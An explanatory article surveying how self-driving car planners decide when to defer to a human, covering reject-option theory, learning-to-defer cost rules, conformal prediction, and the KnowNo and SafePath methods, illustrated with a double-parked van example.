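# Handing control to a human when a self-driving car's candidate plans disagree

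## How a planner produces options and what it can do when they conflict

A self-driving car runs the same loop of software several times a second. Sensors feed a perception system that locates the road and everything on it, a prediction system estimates where other road users will go, and a planner picks the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. A controller turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake. Usually one plan is clearly best, and the car follows it. Sometimes several plans look about equally good, or equally doubtful, and the software must pick one anyway, wait, stop, or pass the decision to a human. Passing a decision, or control of the car, to a human is called deferral. Deferral makes a trip safer only if the human does better than the planner would have, and most published deferral rules assume that the human will.

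### Generating and scoring candidate plans

Many planners first generate candidate plans, each a path with speeds, and then score them. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface*, a design document for an open-source driving system, divides this work between a generator and a selector. The generator can be a set of hand-written rules, a neural network, or several of these running side by side. The selector first rejects any candidate that exceeds the vehicle's physical limits, crosses a map boundary that no car may cross, or fails a check on traffic lights or crosswalks. It then scores the remaining candidates on safety risk, on which generator produced them and, optionally, on other measures of quality, and sends the top one to the controller. Version 2.0.0 of Autoware does not yet launch this selector, and its learned planner produces one candidate at a time by default.

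If a delivery van is double-parked in the car's lane on a two-way street, the planner might return four candidate plans with scores that add up to 1.

| Plan | Manoeuvre | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pass on the left, slowly | 0.40 |
| B | Pass on the left, slightly faster | 0.35 |
| C | Wait behind the van | 0.20 |
| D | Squeeze past on the right | 0.05 |

An Autoware-type selector uses only the order of the scores, so it drives plan A here and would also do so if the scores were 0.97 for A and 0.01 for each of the others. A's actual score of 0.40 is fairly weak support. But A and B go through the same gap at slightly different speeds, so one could also add their scores to get 0.75 for passing on the left. The SafePath rule depends on whether such plans count as one choice. If an oncoming car is hidden behind the van, however, A and B are both wrong for the same reason, and C is right.

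### Why several plans can score well

Sometimes the road allows more than one good choice. The Autoware document gives the example of when to change lanes, where staying in lane and moving over can be equally valid and drivers differ in which they prefer. The choice between A and B is of this kind, so a human who makes it expresses a preference but adds hardly any safety.

Sometimes the uncertainty is about what other people will do. At a merge, either car may yield to the other, but only one of these can happen. A cyclist coming towards the van may keep riding or stop to let the car through. More training data will not resolve this uncertainty, but watching her for another second might. A remote human looking at the same video cannot know her intentions either, and may or may not predict what she will do better than the software does.

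Sometimes the scene is unlike anything in the training data. For example, the van might belong to a road crew, with a worker waving traffic through using a gesture that isn't in the data. A person's general knowledge is most likely to help in these cases.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can withhold a prediction, distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies where the inputs do not determine the answer or where the model has the wrong form to capture it, and more data would not help in either case. Novelty rejection applies where an input is too far from the training examples for the model's output to be trusted. A rejection rule based on the model's output can catch ambiguity, but it is only as good as the confidence measure it uses. A separate filter that compares each new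 input with the training set, without using the model's output, typically catches only novelty.

A planner's scores do not show which of these situations the car is in. Scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20 could equally come from a choice between acceptable plans, a cyclist who hasn't decided where to go, or a scene the planner can't interpret, and the sensible response differs in each case.

### Driving on, waiting, stopping and asking

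The car can execute its top plan, or keep its options open and wait for the scene to become clearer. It can also make a minimal-risk stop, halting in the safest place it can reach without human help. Behind the van, such a stop looks much like plan C, but in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing it is a far worse option. Finally, the car can ask a human for advice or have a human take over the driving.

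"A human" covers three different jobs.

- **The driver in the seat** has the pedals and a direct view, but may not have been watching, and needs some seconds to understand the scene and act.
- **The remote assistant** sits elsewhere, answers a question or approves a plan, and leaves the driving to the car. Some laws oblige the car to offer manoeuvres for approval.
- **The remote driver** steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link, so that any delay or dropout in the link becomes a delay in the driving.

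A slow answer from a remote assistant mostly just delays the car, provided it can wait where it is, whereas a slow reaction from someone who is steering can cause a collision. A wrong answer is dangerous in all three jobs, although a car that keeps driving itself may still brake for an obstacle the assistant overlooked. Any figure for "human error" therefore applies only to the job and the kind of question for which it was measured.

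Waiting is less passive than it sounds. Research on it goes under the name of contingency planning, and it rests on the fact that a car which plans again every tenth of a second never has to commit to the whole of a plan. Only the opening stretch has to be right. In 2021 Cui, Casas and colleagues, in *LookOut*, presented a system that predicts a set of distinct futures for the whole scene, then looks for a single opening action with a separate continuation for each future. It minimises

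max over futures Y of c(opening, Y) + Σ p(Yᵢ) · g(end of opening, Yᵢ)

Here c is the sum of penalties for outcomes such as collisions, broken traffic rules and discomfort, p(Yᵢ) is the estimated probability of future i, and g is the cost of the best continuation if that future occurs. Because of the maximum, the opening has to be acceptable even in the worst of the predicted futures. The probabilities keep the car from braking hard now for something unlikely that it could still avoid two seconds later. Behind the van, this might mean edging left far enough to see past it, but slowly enough to pull back in.

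With contingency planning, the car collided in 7.93% of simulated runs, which were reconstructed from real drives that the team had picked for difficulty. With the same predictions but a planner that commits to one long trajectory, it collided in 12.80%, so contingency planning cut collisions by 38%. It also got the car further along its route, 62.65 metres on average compared with 55.87. No human took part in the runs, which lasted about 18 seconds each. Contingency planning protects only against futures the predictor generated.

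Later evidence is more mixed. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a diffusion model, a neural network that produces trajectories by removing noise from random ones step by step. The planner keeps three possible four-second openings, extends each into three different eight-second futures, and picks the plan with the best average score across those futures. If no opening passes the safety check, the car makes an emergency stop. On one test set of the nuPlan driving benchmark, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car, this scoring raised the comfort score from 89.04 to 94.28 compared with ordinary scoring over the same eight seconds. The collision score, where higher is better, fell slightly from 98.73 to 98.26. Plain averaging can also select a plan that ends badly in one of the three futures because it scores well in the other two. The maximum in *LookOut*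 avoids this problem for the opening. Zhong and colleagues list the missing likelihoods of the futures as a limitation.

Contingency planning is an alternative to asking a human only when waiting will resolve the uncertainty. If the driver of a stopped van has gone to lunch, for example, the car could keep its options open for an hour without learning anything new.

### When asking is worth its cost

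The classical rule for declining to answer comes from pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule. A system that declines more often makes fewer errors but leaves more cases undecided. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal a penalty of c, the system should answer only when its best answer has a probability above 1 − c of being correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no case with c = 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision.

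For a car, the gap between the harm of an error and the harm of asking is wider. Suppose a crash counts as 1,000 units of harm and asking a human counts as 5, for the delay and the person's time. Asking is then 5/1,000 as bad as an error, so the car should act alone only if it is more than 99.5% sure. In the van scene the chance of error is 2%, so the car asks.

That calculation puts a price on the question and none on the answer. It treats the human as someone who is always right. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the rule in a form that allows for a fallible expert: defer when the machine's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking. Rearranged for the car, and leaving ties aside, it should ask only if

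cost of asking + human's expected error cost < machine's expected error cost

Acting alone in the van scene has an expected cost of 2% of 1,000, or 20. What asking costs depends on who answers.

| Human's chance of error | Cost of asking + human's error cost | Machine acts alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 + 0 = 5 | 20 | Ask |
| 1% | 5 + 10 = 15 | 20 | Ask |
| 1.5% | 5 + 15 = 20 | 20 | Tie |
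| 1.8% | 5 + 18 = 23 | 20 | Act |

The human in the bottom row is still more reliable than the machine, but asking them still does more harm than good. The same comparison can include other responses, such as a minimal-risk stop behind the van. If that stop had an expected loss of 12, counting the delay and the chance of a rear-end collision, it would be better than both driving on and asking the person with a 1% error rate.

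Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to defer. Soen and colleagues say that deferral is useful only to the extent that the expert handles the task better than the model. When the planner and the human are equally unsure whether the cyclist will stop, the 5-unit penalty for deferring brings no benefit.

The right decision changes somewhere between a human error rate of 1% and 1.8%, and few operators could measure a person's error rate that finely for rare scenes. Even with 2,000 scored decisions, the standard error on a rate of this size is about a quarter of a percentage point. The relevant rate is also specific to the scenes the car sends, which are the hard ones, so a person's average over ordinary traffic may understate it.

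The human's error rate also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's method lets the human's chance of being right vary with time. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one case to the next, tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and shifts work back to the machine when they get worse. It outperformed rules that assume a constant expert in tests on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech detection. None of the tests involved driving, and the experts were simulated, though for the image task their drift followed the accuracy curves of real annotators. The formula still carries over to driving, so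 a remote assistant who errs 1% of the time at nine o'clock and 1.8% of the time at the end of a shift should get the van question in the morning but not in the evening.

The cost of asking can also change. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that can refer questions to human experts, whose limited capacity makes cases queue for review. If a queue raised the cost of asking about the van from 5 to 12, asking even the human with a 1% error rate would be the worse choice, at 22 against 20. The paper also addresses missing feedback, since nobody checks the machine's answer when the system accepts it. Mou and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they can observe the human's accuracy only on cases that went to the human. An operator who wants both error rates for the same scenes has to make a separate effort to collect them.

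The machine's 2% still has to come from the planner's own scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities it uses contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which did better on satellite-type sensor images. A neural network's scores are also estimates that can contain errors.

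### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the late 1990s, can turn a planner's untrustworthy scores into a set of options with a known error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the common version, split conformal prediction.

1. Collect a calibration set, say 500 scenes that the planner never saw in training, each with a label for the correct plan.
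2. For each scene, compute a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the correct plan fits the planner's own opinion. A simple choice is 1 minus the score the planner gave to the correct plan. If the correct plan got 0.40, the nonconformity score is 0.60.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate α, say 10%. Sort the n nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 500 scenes that is the 451st. Call its value q; it is, near enough, the 90% quantile, the value that nine scores in ten do not exceed.
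4. In a new scene, keep every plan whose nonconformity score is at most q. The plans that remain form the prediction set.

The four van plans have nonconformity scores of 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95. If calibration gave q = 0.85, the prediction set would contain A, B and C and exclude only the squeeze on the right. If it gave q = 0.70, the set would contain only A and B, which both pass on the left.

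Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the correct plan, and the method guarantees at least 90% of it here. If the new scene is the same sort of scene as the 500 used for calibration, the score of its correct plan is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 501 when added to the calibration scores. The correct plan stays in the set whenever that rank is 451 or lower, which happens with probability 451/501, just over 90% (ties can only raise it). A poor planner gets the same guarantee, but its sets are large and rule out very little.

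"The same sort of scene" means that the scenes are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random observations as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition, but driving scenes often do not. If an operator calibrates a planner in a dry autumn and runs it in snow, anyone could tell the new scenes from those in the calibration set, and the 1-in-501 argument fails at its first step.

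Step 1 assumes that each scene has one correct plan, but there are often two. If the label records what one careful driver did, coverage means that the set contains that driver's choice. A set can miss the label and still contain a safe plan. It can also contain both the label and a dangerous plan, and the guarantee doesn't determine which one the car should drive.

Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee is only an average across scenes. If 950 of 1,000 scenes are easy and 50 are hard, a method that covers 900 of the easy ones and none of the hard ones has exactly 90% coverage. This example is extreme, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score in step 2 tends to give hard subgroups too little coverage and easy ones too much. They describe a different score, which adds up the planner's scores from the top plan down to the correct one and avoids much of the problem. The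 imbalance is a problem for a deferral rule because the hard scenes are the ones where people would want a human to take over.

A better score cannot remove this limitation altogether. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, start from the known result that exact coverage for a given individual case is impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data, and look for weaker guarantees that are achievable. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also shows that conformal prediction cannot offer any nontrivial guarantee conditional on the particular input. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that guarantees are possible for large groups of cases. An operator with several hundred labelled scenes of double-parked vans could calibrate on those alone and have 90% coverage for double-parked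 vans. No such collection exists for the road worker with the strange gesture, so the operator cannot guarantee the same coverage there.

Coverage also depends on which scenes happen to be in the calibration set. If a batch of 500 scenes is slightly easier or harder than usual, the long-run coverage of a car calibrated on it will be somewhat off 90%. By the formula in Angelopoulos and colleagues, which assumes independent scenes, the standard deviation of that coverage is about 1.3 percentage points with 500 scenes and about 4 with 50.

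One line of work gives up exchangeability and the prediction set together. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, calibrate the decision itself, through a dial λ that runs from cautious to bold. After each step the system observes its loss ℓ, a number between 0 and 1, and resets the dial:

λ(next) = λ(now) + η · (ε − ℓ)

Here ε is the tolerable average loss and η sets how fast the dial moves. The next decision is more cautious after a loss above ε and bolder after a loss below it. If some cautious setting is safe within a fixed number of steps, the average loss over time can exceed ε by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero, however the environment changes. In a test among recorded pedestrians, a simulated robot using the method avoided collisions when η was large enough and ran into people when η was close to zero. The bound is again on an average,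 but over time instead of over scenes, and the dial moves only after the loss has occurred.

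## KnowNo: asking whenever more than one option survives

Conformal prediction narrows the options to a prediction set, but it doesn't determine what to do when the set contains several. Under the simplest rule, the machine acts if one option is left and otherwise asks a human. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-size rule in research on household and tabletop robots. It is part of KnowNo, a system for robots that use a large language model to plan from written instructions. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The instruction doesn't specify which bowl, and the metal one could start a fire.

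### From an instruction to a question

KnowNo works in four steps.

1. The language model receives a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. It writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
2. The model then gets the five options as a multiple-choice question, to be answered with a single letter. The probabilities it assigns to the five letters are the scores.
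3. Conformal calibration on 400 labelled scenes sets a cutoff, and every option that scores at least that much stays in the prediction set.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a human sees the set and picks the correct option, or halts the robot if the correct option is missing. If the correct choice is "not listed", the human supplies the action.

Step 2 uses a single letter for each option because a language model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length, so a long option can score badly just for being long. In simulation, Ren and colleagues compared letter scores with whole-sentence scores at the same target. For the easiest type of instruction, the deferral rate (the share of decisions passed to a human) rose from 18% with letter scores to 32% with sentence scores. For instructions with vague quantities, where the options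 varied most in length, it rose from 79% to 100%.

### What the guarantee assumes

The user chooses a success target, say 85%. KnowNo then guarantees, with 99% probability over the choice of calibration scenes, that the robot will complete at least 85% of new tasks from the same source. To reach that 99%, KnowNo calibrates to a level stricter than the target, about 89% here by the paper's formula.

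The robot carries out the correct option if it is the only one in the set, and otherwise the human picks it from the options there. The robot therefore fails only when the set omits the correct option, which happens in at most 15% of tasks. This bound holds only if the human always picks correctly, the robot can physically carry out the chosen option, and the text describes the scene accurately. Ren and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations and suggest adding human error to the framework in future work.

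A rough correction for human error is easy to derive. If the robot asks in a share h of tasks and the human answers wrongly in a share e of those, then

completed tasks ≥ target − h × e

With a target of 85%, a deferral rate of 67% and a human error rate of 5%, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 81.7%. At the same human error rate, it falls further if the robot asks more often.

Tasks with several steps need a different calibration, because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are no longer exchangeable. KnowNo treats the whole task as one data point and scores it by the lowest score of the correct option at any step. If the correct options scored 0.70, 0.35 and 0.60, the task scores 0.35. Calibrating on these lowest scores gives a single cutoff for every step. If the lowest-scoring correct option clears the cutoff, all the others do too, so the guarantee covers the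 complete task. This cutoff tends to be lower than the one for single steps, so more options pass and the robot asks more questions.

The calibration sequences contain only correct earlier actions, so a wrong action can lead the robot into situations unlike those it was calibrated on, as noted in the proof. If a car drives on after a human gives a wrong answer, the cutoff may no longer suit the scenes that follow.

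### Tests in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle" for bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl"). Across 200 trials of each type with a target of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the other methods. It deferred in 18% of trials with vague objects, 79% with vague numbers and 69% with vague positions.

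The other tests used physical robots, but the planning figures for the two-armed robot come from a larger set of scenarios than its ten physical trials.

| Task | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's tastes, in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Fetching and disposing of things in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
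| Moving objects with two arms, all instructions ambiguous | 85% | 84% | 9 of 10 trials | 92% |

Without help, the planner was right in 41% of the sorting trials and 62% of the kitchen trials. The kitchen robot failed at some tasks it had planned correctly because its low-level actions worked only about 86% of the time. A simpler method, which adds options from the highest-scoring down until their scores reach a fixed total, needed help in 81% of kitchen trials to plan as well as KnowNo.

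Ren and colleagues assumed in these experiments that the human helped faithfully, and they simulated the person whose tastes determined the food sorting. The results are therefore good evidence that the calibration works, but no evidence of how well people answer when asked for help.

### Counting plans behind the van

In the van example, a cutoff of 0.30 keeps plan A (0.40) and plan B (0.35) and removes the other two. Two plans remain, so the car asks a human, although both pass on the left and differ only slightly in speed. If the planner had proposed a single plan to pass on the left, with the combined score of 0.75, the car would have driven on without asking.

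KnowNo mostly avoids this problem in its original setting, because its prompt gets the language model to write options that differ in meaning. Opening the top drawer and putting the sponge in it should appear only once, even though it can be phrased in many ways. A driving planner works in metres and seconds, so a small change in position or timing produces another plan. If it samples 20 paths, a dozen may go through the same gap. The number of paths then depends more on how densely the planner samples than on how uncertain it is about what to do.

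Calibration doesn't fix this. Suppose the planner spreads the 0.75 over ten nearly identical passes, each scoring 0.075. If such scenes are common, the correct plan often scores that low, and the cutoff has to drop to keep it in the set. The other nine passes then stay in too. In a driving test for SafePath, a later rule that accounts for similarity, KnowNo's deferral rate was 100%.

KnowNo has a version for tasks with several acceptable answers, such as a request for a cola when both Coke and Pepsi are on the counter. This version calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest score, which can raise the cutoff and shrink the sets of surviving options. The robot still asks for help if both drinks survive.

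KnowNo can also fail to ask when it should. In one kitchen trial, the instruction to put the soda in the drawer could have meant either of two drawers, but only the top one survived as an option, so the robot did not ask. The person happened to mean that drawer, and Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the model's bias towards top drawers. Similarly, a car whose planner gave plan A a score of 0.90 would pass the van without asking, even if the van hid an oncoming car. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) notes more generally that robots cannot ask for help with failures they do not recognise.

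### Reducing needless questions

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024), the first major revision of KnowNo, improved the scores but still asked for help whenever more than one option survived. It uses a collection of 400 past tasks. Humans marked the valid options for each task, and the language model wrote an explanation of why they were valid. For a new task, the planner retrieves the three most similar cases and reasons from them before scoring its options. The table gives results for GPT-4 on 200 household tasks with an emphasis on safety. The target for the two conformal methods was 85%.

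| Method | Correct option in the set | Deferral rate | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong when certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning alone | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo asked about half of the clear tasks, and introspective planning nearly eliminated these questions. The last column matters more for a car because it covers the cases where the system acts alone and nobody checks its choice. KnowNo was wrong in over a third of those cases. It still roughly met its overall target because the target is an average that includes the many tasks where a human chooses.

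The version without conformal prediction did best on every measure except the deferral rate, but it has no guarantee. Liang and colleagues also point out that the calibration treats options as mutually exclusive, although A and B don't exclude each other in any useful sense. They tried calibrating on whole sets of valid options instead, but the results were overly cautious.

KnowNo did less well on a harder test, *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, one ambiguous and one clear. The paper also tested two other conformal methods and two simple baselines. The robot typically either always asked for help or never did. With every model tested, KnowNo's sets were larger for the ambiguous task in fewer than half of the pairs. Having the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate predictions in most cases. The models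 were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all long superseded, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. They do show that a robot can have a valid coverage guarantee and still ask at the wrong times.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the planner itself to produce smaller sets. It adds a training penalty when the set contains both the correct action and its strongest alternative. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the deferral rate fell from 12.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 9.7%, while coverage stayed at 98.7%. The share of missions completed without any question rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. A driving planner trained this way might learn to favour A clearly over B, which would end the needless question without any measure of similarity. The method still asks whenever the set contains more than one option, and it still assumes that the human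 answers accurately.

Other successors change what happens when several options survive. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a robot unsure which object a person means can compare sizes or distances, choose at random or ask. Choosing at random would be fine between A and B, but not between A and C if there may be an oncoming car. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) replaces the single uncertainty score with separate signals for ambiguity, hallucination and semantic conflict, and lets the robot reject an instruction as well as execute it or ask for clarification.

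### When the robot or the helper can fail

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Its system samples several motions, predicts the result of each, and has a vision-language model choose the description that fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one motion survives calibration, the robot executes it. If several do, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" survives, it asks a human to correct the movement, and later learns from the correction. This separates quick questions from more demanding interventions, much like the difference between remote assistance and remote driving. Like KnowNo, the system treats the person's answer as correct.

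*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to dropping the assumption that the helper is perfect. It concerns robots that turn images and instructions directly into movements. A predictor estimates how far the robot's action is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the system runs complete calibration tasks at each candidate value, with the expert stepping in when asked, and counts the failures. It keeps only the candidates with few enough failures to pass a statistical test, then picks the one that led to the fewest requests for help. With a tolerated failure rate of 10%, 100 calibration tasks and 95% confidence, a single candidate could have at most 4 failures. With ten candidates, each could have at most 2, because every extra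 candidate is another chance to pass by luck.

The method raised average task success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of robot that could not ask. It counts failures after the expert has helped, so the count would include failures caused by the expert's mistakes during calibration. The guarantee could therefore in principle cover a fallible human, provided the people who answer later are no worse than that expert. But Liu and colleagues train the predictor on the expert's actions as ground truth, and their decision rule has no term for expert error. To use the method for cars, an operator would have to run every calibration scene at every candidate threshold with real remote staff answering.

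*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) includes an example of how many bad plans a poor checker can let through. GPT-4 checked 100 plans for rearranging blocks, 45 of which were invalid. It accepted 38 of the 45 and rejected one valid plan, so 100 checks prevented only seven bad executions. The same arithmetic applies when the checker is a person.

There is little evidence on the corresponding numbers for people. According to *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), earlier studies of robots' help requests did not account for how people with different knowledge of the scene or the robot perform on the same request. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise concludes that prediction sets are poorly understood as an aid to human decisions. A set that contains the correct option 90% of the time may still be bad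 to show to someone who has to choose from it.

### The case for counting

The set-size rule leads to needless questions, but it doesn't need a measure of how similar two plans are, which could be wrong. Plans A and B differ only slightly in speed, but if an oncoming car is a few seconds away, B might clear the gap while A doesn't. With a measure based on the distance between paths, the car could treat them as one choice and follow A, whereas under the set-size rule it would send both to a human.

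Merging plans also weakens the guarantee, because it then depends on every plan in a group being acceptable whenever one of them is, an assumption that needs separate evidence.

However, this advantage is smaller than it looks. KnowNo prompts the language model for options with different meanings, so the model must already judge how similar the options are before any are counted. And sending A and B to a human helps only if they can see, from a video feed and within a few seconds, the difference in speed that the similarity measure would have missed.

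## SafePath: driving on when options agree, deferring when they diverge

SafePath keeps KnowNo's calibrated filter but changes what happens next. If several plans remain, the car compares them and calls on a human only if at least two differ clearly. It would therefore treat plans A and B, which pass the van at slightly different speeds, as one choice. Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea (2025) designed *SafePath* for cars that plan with large language models, because these models can be overconfident and hallucinate parts of a scene.

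### From candidate paths to a decision

SafePath has two language models and two further steps.

1. The first model reads a description of the scene and proposes several candidate paths.
2. The second model receives these paths as a multiple-choice question and scores them.
3. Conformal prediction removes the paths with poor scores, with a cutoff that should keep a safe path in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α.
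4. A decision stage chooses between driving and deferring.

The decision stage follows four rules.

- If no path is left, a human takes over.
- If one path is left, the car follows it.
- If several are left and every pair has a similarity of at least δ, the car follows the one with the lowest predicted collision score.
- If several are left and even one pair has a similarity below δ, a human takes over.

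Doula and colleagues call two paths δ-equivalent when their similarity reaches δ. For a set S with several paths, the car drives on only if

min over all pairs (i, j) in S of similarity(i, j) ≥ δ

The word "equivalent" is a little misleading because, unlike equivalence in mathematics, δ-equivalence can hold between X and Y and between Y and Z but not between X and Z. Suppose similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, and three paths have arrows at 0, 20 and 40 degrees. Neighbouring arrows have a similarity of 0.94, while the outer two have only 0.77. With δ = 0.90, the first path matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. The car therefore has to check every pair, which means ten comparisons for five paths.

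Adding a path to the set can break a consensus but can't create one unless the set was empty. Raising the coverage level therefore makes the sets larger and usually leads to more deferrals, even if δ stays the same.

### The van with two and with three surviving plans

Suppose the similarity is 0.97 between A and B, 0.78 between A and C, and 0.76 between B and C, with δ = 0.90. The predicted collision scores are 0.02 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.01 for C.

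If the filter leaves {A, B}, the only pair is above the threshold. The car compares the collision scores and drives A, passing slowly on the left, whereas KnowNo would have asked a human.

If the filter leaves {A, B, C}, two pairs are below the threshold, so a human takes over before the car compares collision scores. If the car always took the path with the lowest collision score, it would choose C and wait behind the van. The human here may do more to keep the car moving than to make it safer.

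The scene is the same in both cases, but the conformal cutoff differs. In the earlier example, it was q = 0.70 for the smaller set and q = 0.85 for the larger one. So a more cautious coverage target can add plan C to the set and send the scene to a human when a less cautious target would let the car pass by itself.

The smaller set is also more worrying if the van hides an oncoming car, because the self-driving car then drives on when its two plans agree, even though both are wrong. One language model proposed both paths from the same description of the scene, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. If that description leaves out the oncoming car, twenty paths could agree as easily as two.

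### What the guarantee covers

Doula and colleagues prove that SafePath produces a safe trajectory with a probability of at least 1 − α, or 90% when α = 0.10. The proof starts from the coverage of the prediction set, which is all that calibration establishes, and then goes through the possible outcomes of the decision stage.

When only one path survives, it is safe if the set contains a safe path. But the 90% coverage is an average over all scenes, and it can be lower in scenes where only one path survives. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage can be far below its nominal level in cases selected by a data-dependent rule. For example, in 1,000 scenes with 90% coverage, 100 sets lack a safe path. If 200 of the 1,000 sets contain a single path, all 100 failures could be among those 200. Overall coverage would still be 90%, but the car would follow an unsafe path in half of the single-path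 scenes. KnowNo's high error rate when it acted alone shows that this can happen in practice.

The gap is bigger when there is a consensus, because the set can also contain an unsafe path and SafePath's car has to choose between the paths itself. The proof therefore depends on the premise that if one path in a δ-equivalent set is safe, the others are too. The calibration does not test this premise. The conformal step sets the cutoff for the scores, but the user sets δ by hand, so changing δ from 0.95 to 0.50 would not change the coverage.

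The filter also cannot add paths that the first model did not propose. If that model proposes a safe path in 95% of scenes, and the filter keeps a safe path in 90% of those scenes, the set contains one in 85.5% of all scenes. KnowNo can catch some of the remaining scenes because it always adds "an option not listed here" to the question. SafePath's prompt has no such option, so the second model must divide its probability among the proposed paths, however bad they are. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), which also turns planning into a multiple-choice question, describes a related problem. A model that sees the candidate trajectories before it reasons tends to compare them with each other and take shortcuts. It can then pick the least bad of five paths without detecting that all five are bad.

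SafePath's measured coverage was below the target at every α in the experiments. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because a single batch of unusually easy calibration scenes would lower coverage at every α.

The size of the sets is more of a problem. With GPT-4o as the model and α = 0.10, an average of 4.82 paths survived, apparently out of five. A filter that ignored the scene and threw out each path at random one time in ten would keep the correct path 90% of the time, and its sets would average 4.5 paths. Because SafePath's filter removes so few paths, the decision depends mostly on the similarity measure and the collision score, which have no guarantee.

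### Calibrating the choice itself

A guarantee can cover the path that the car actually drives if the calibration includes the selection step. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, do this for planners that pick one path out of several. Their method first fixes the whole procedure, including how the planner proposes paths and how it selects one. It then runs the procedure on recorded drives and compares the clearance that the planner predicted for its chosen path with the clearance it would really have had from other road users. The calibration score is the overestimate:

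overestimate = predicted clearance − actual clearance

The car subtracts the 90% conformal quantile of these scores from the predicted clearance of each new path as a correction. If the result is zero or more, the path gets a certificate.

Chang and Ahmed used 150 recorded drives for calibration and another 150 for testing. When the planner predicted a single future, the correction was 1.43 metres, so a predicted clearance of 0.9 metres would fail. When it sampled many futures and averaged the worst 10% of the clearances, the correction fell to 0.03 metres because the prediction was already conservative. The share of test drives that received a certificate also rose from 68.7% to 87.3%. In 2% of the drives, a certified path would have overlapped with another road user.

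This guarantee is again an average. It limits false certificates to 10% of all drives, which could be as much as 11.5% of certified drives if only 87.3% of drives get a certificate. The correction also varies by location. With a single predicted future, it was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. The guarantee doesn't apply to the closed-loop version of the system because that version used an uncalibrated threshold. The closed-loop version also left the collision figures unchanged.

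Still, the method does not rely on SafePath's premise about similar paths. If A and B look alike but only B clears the oncoming car, the result depends on the clearance of the path the planner selected. A car could defer whenever that path lacks a certificate, without measuring how similar two paths are. This rule would have sent 12.7% of the test drives to a human or another fallback.

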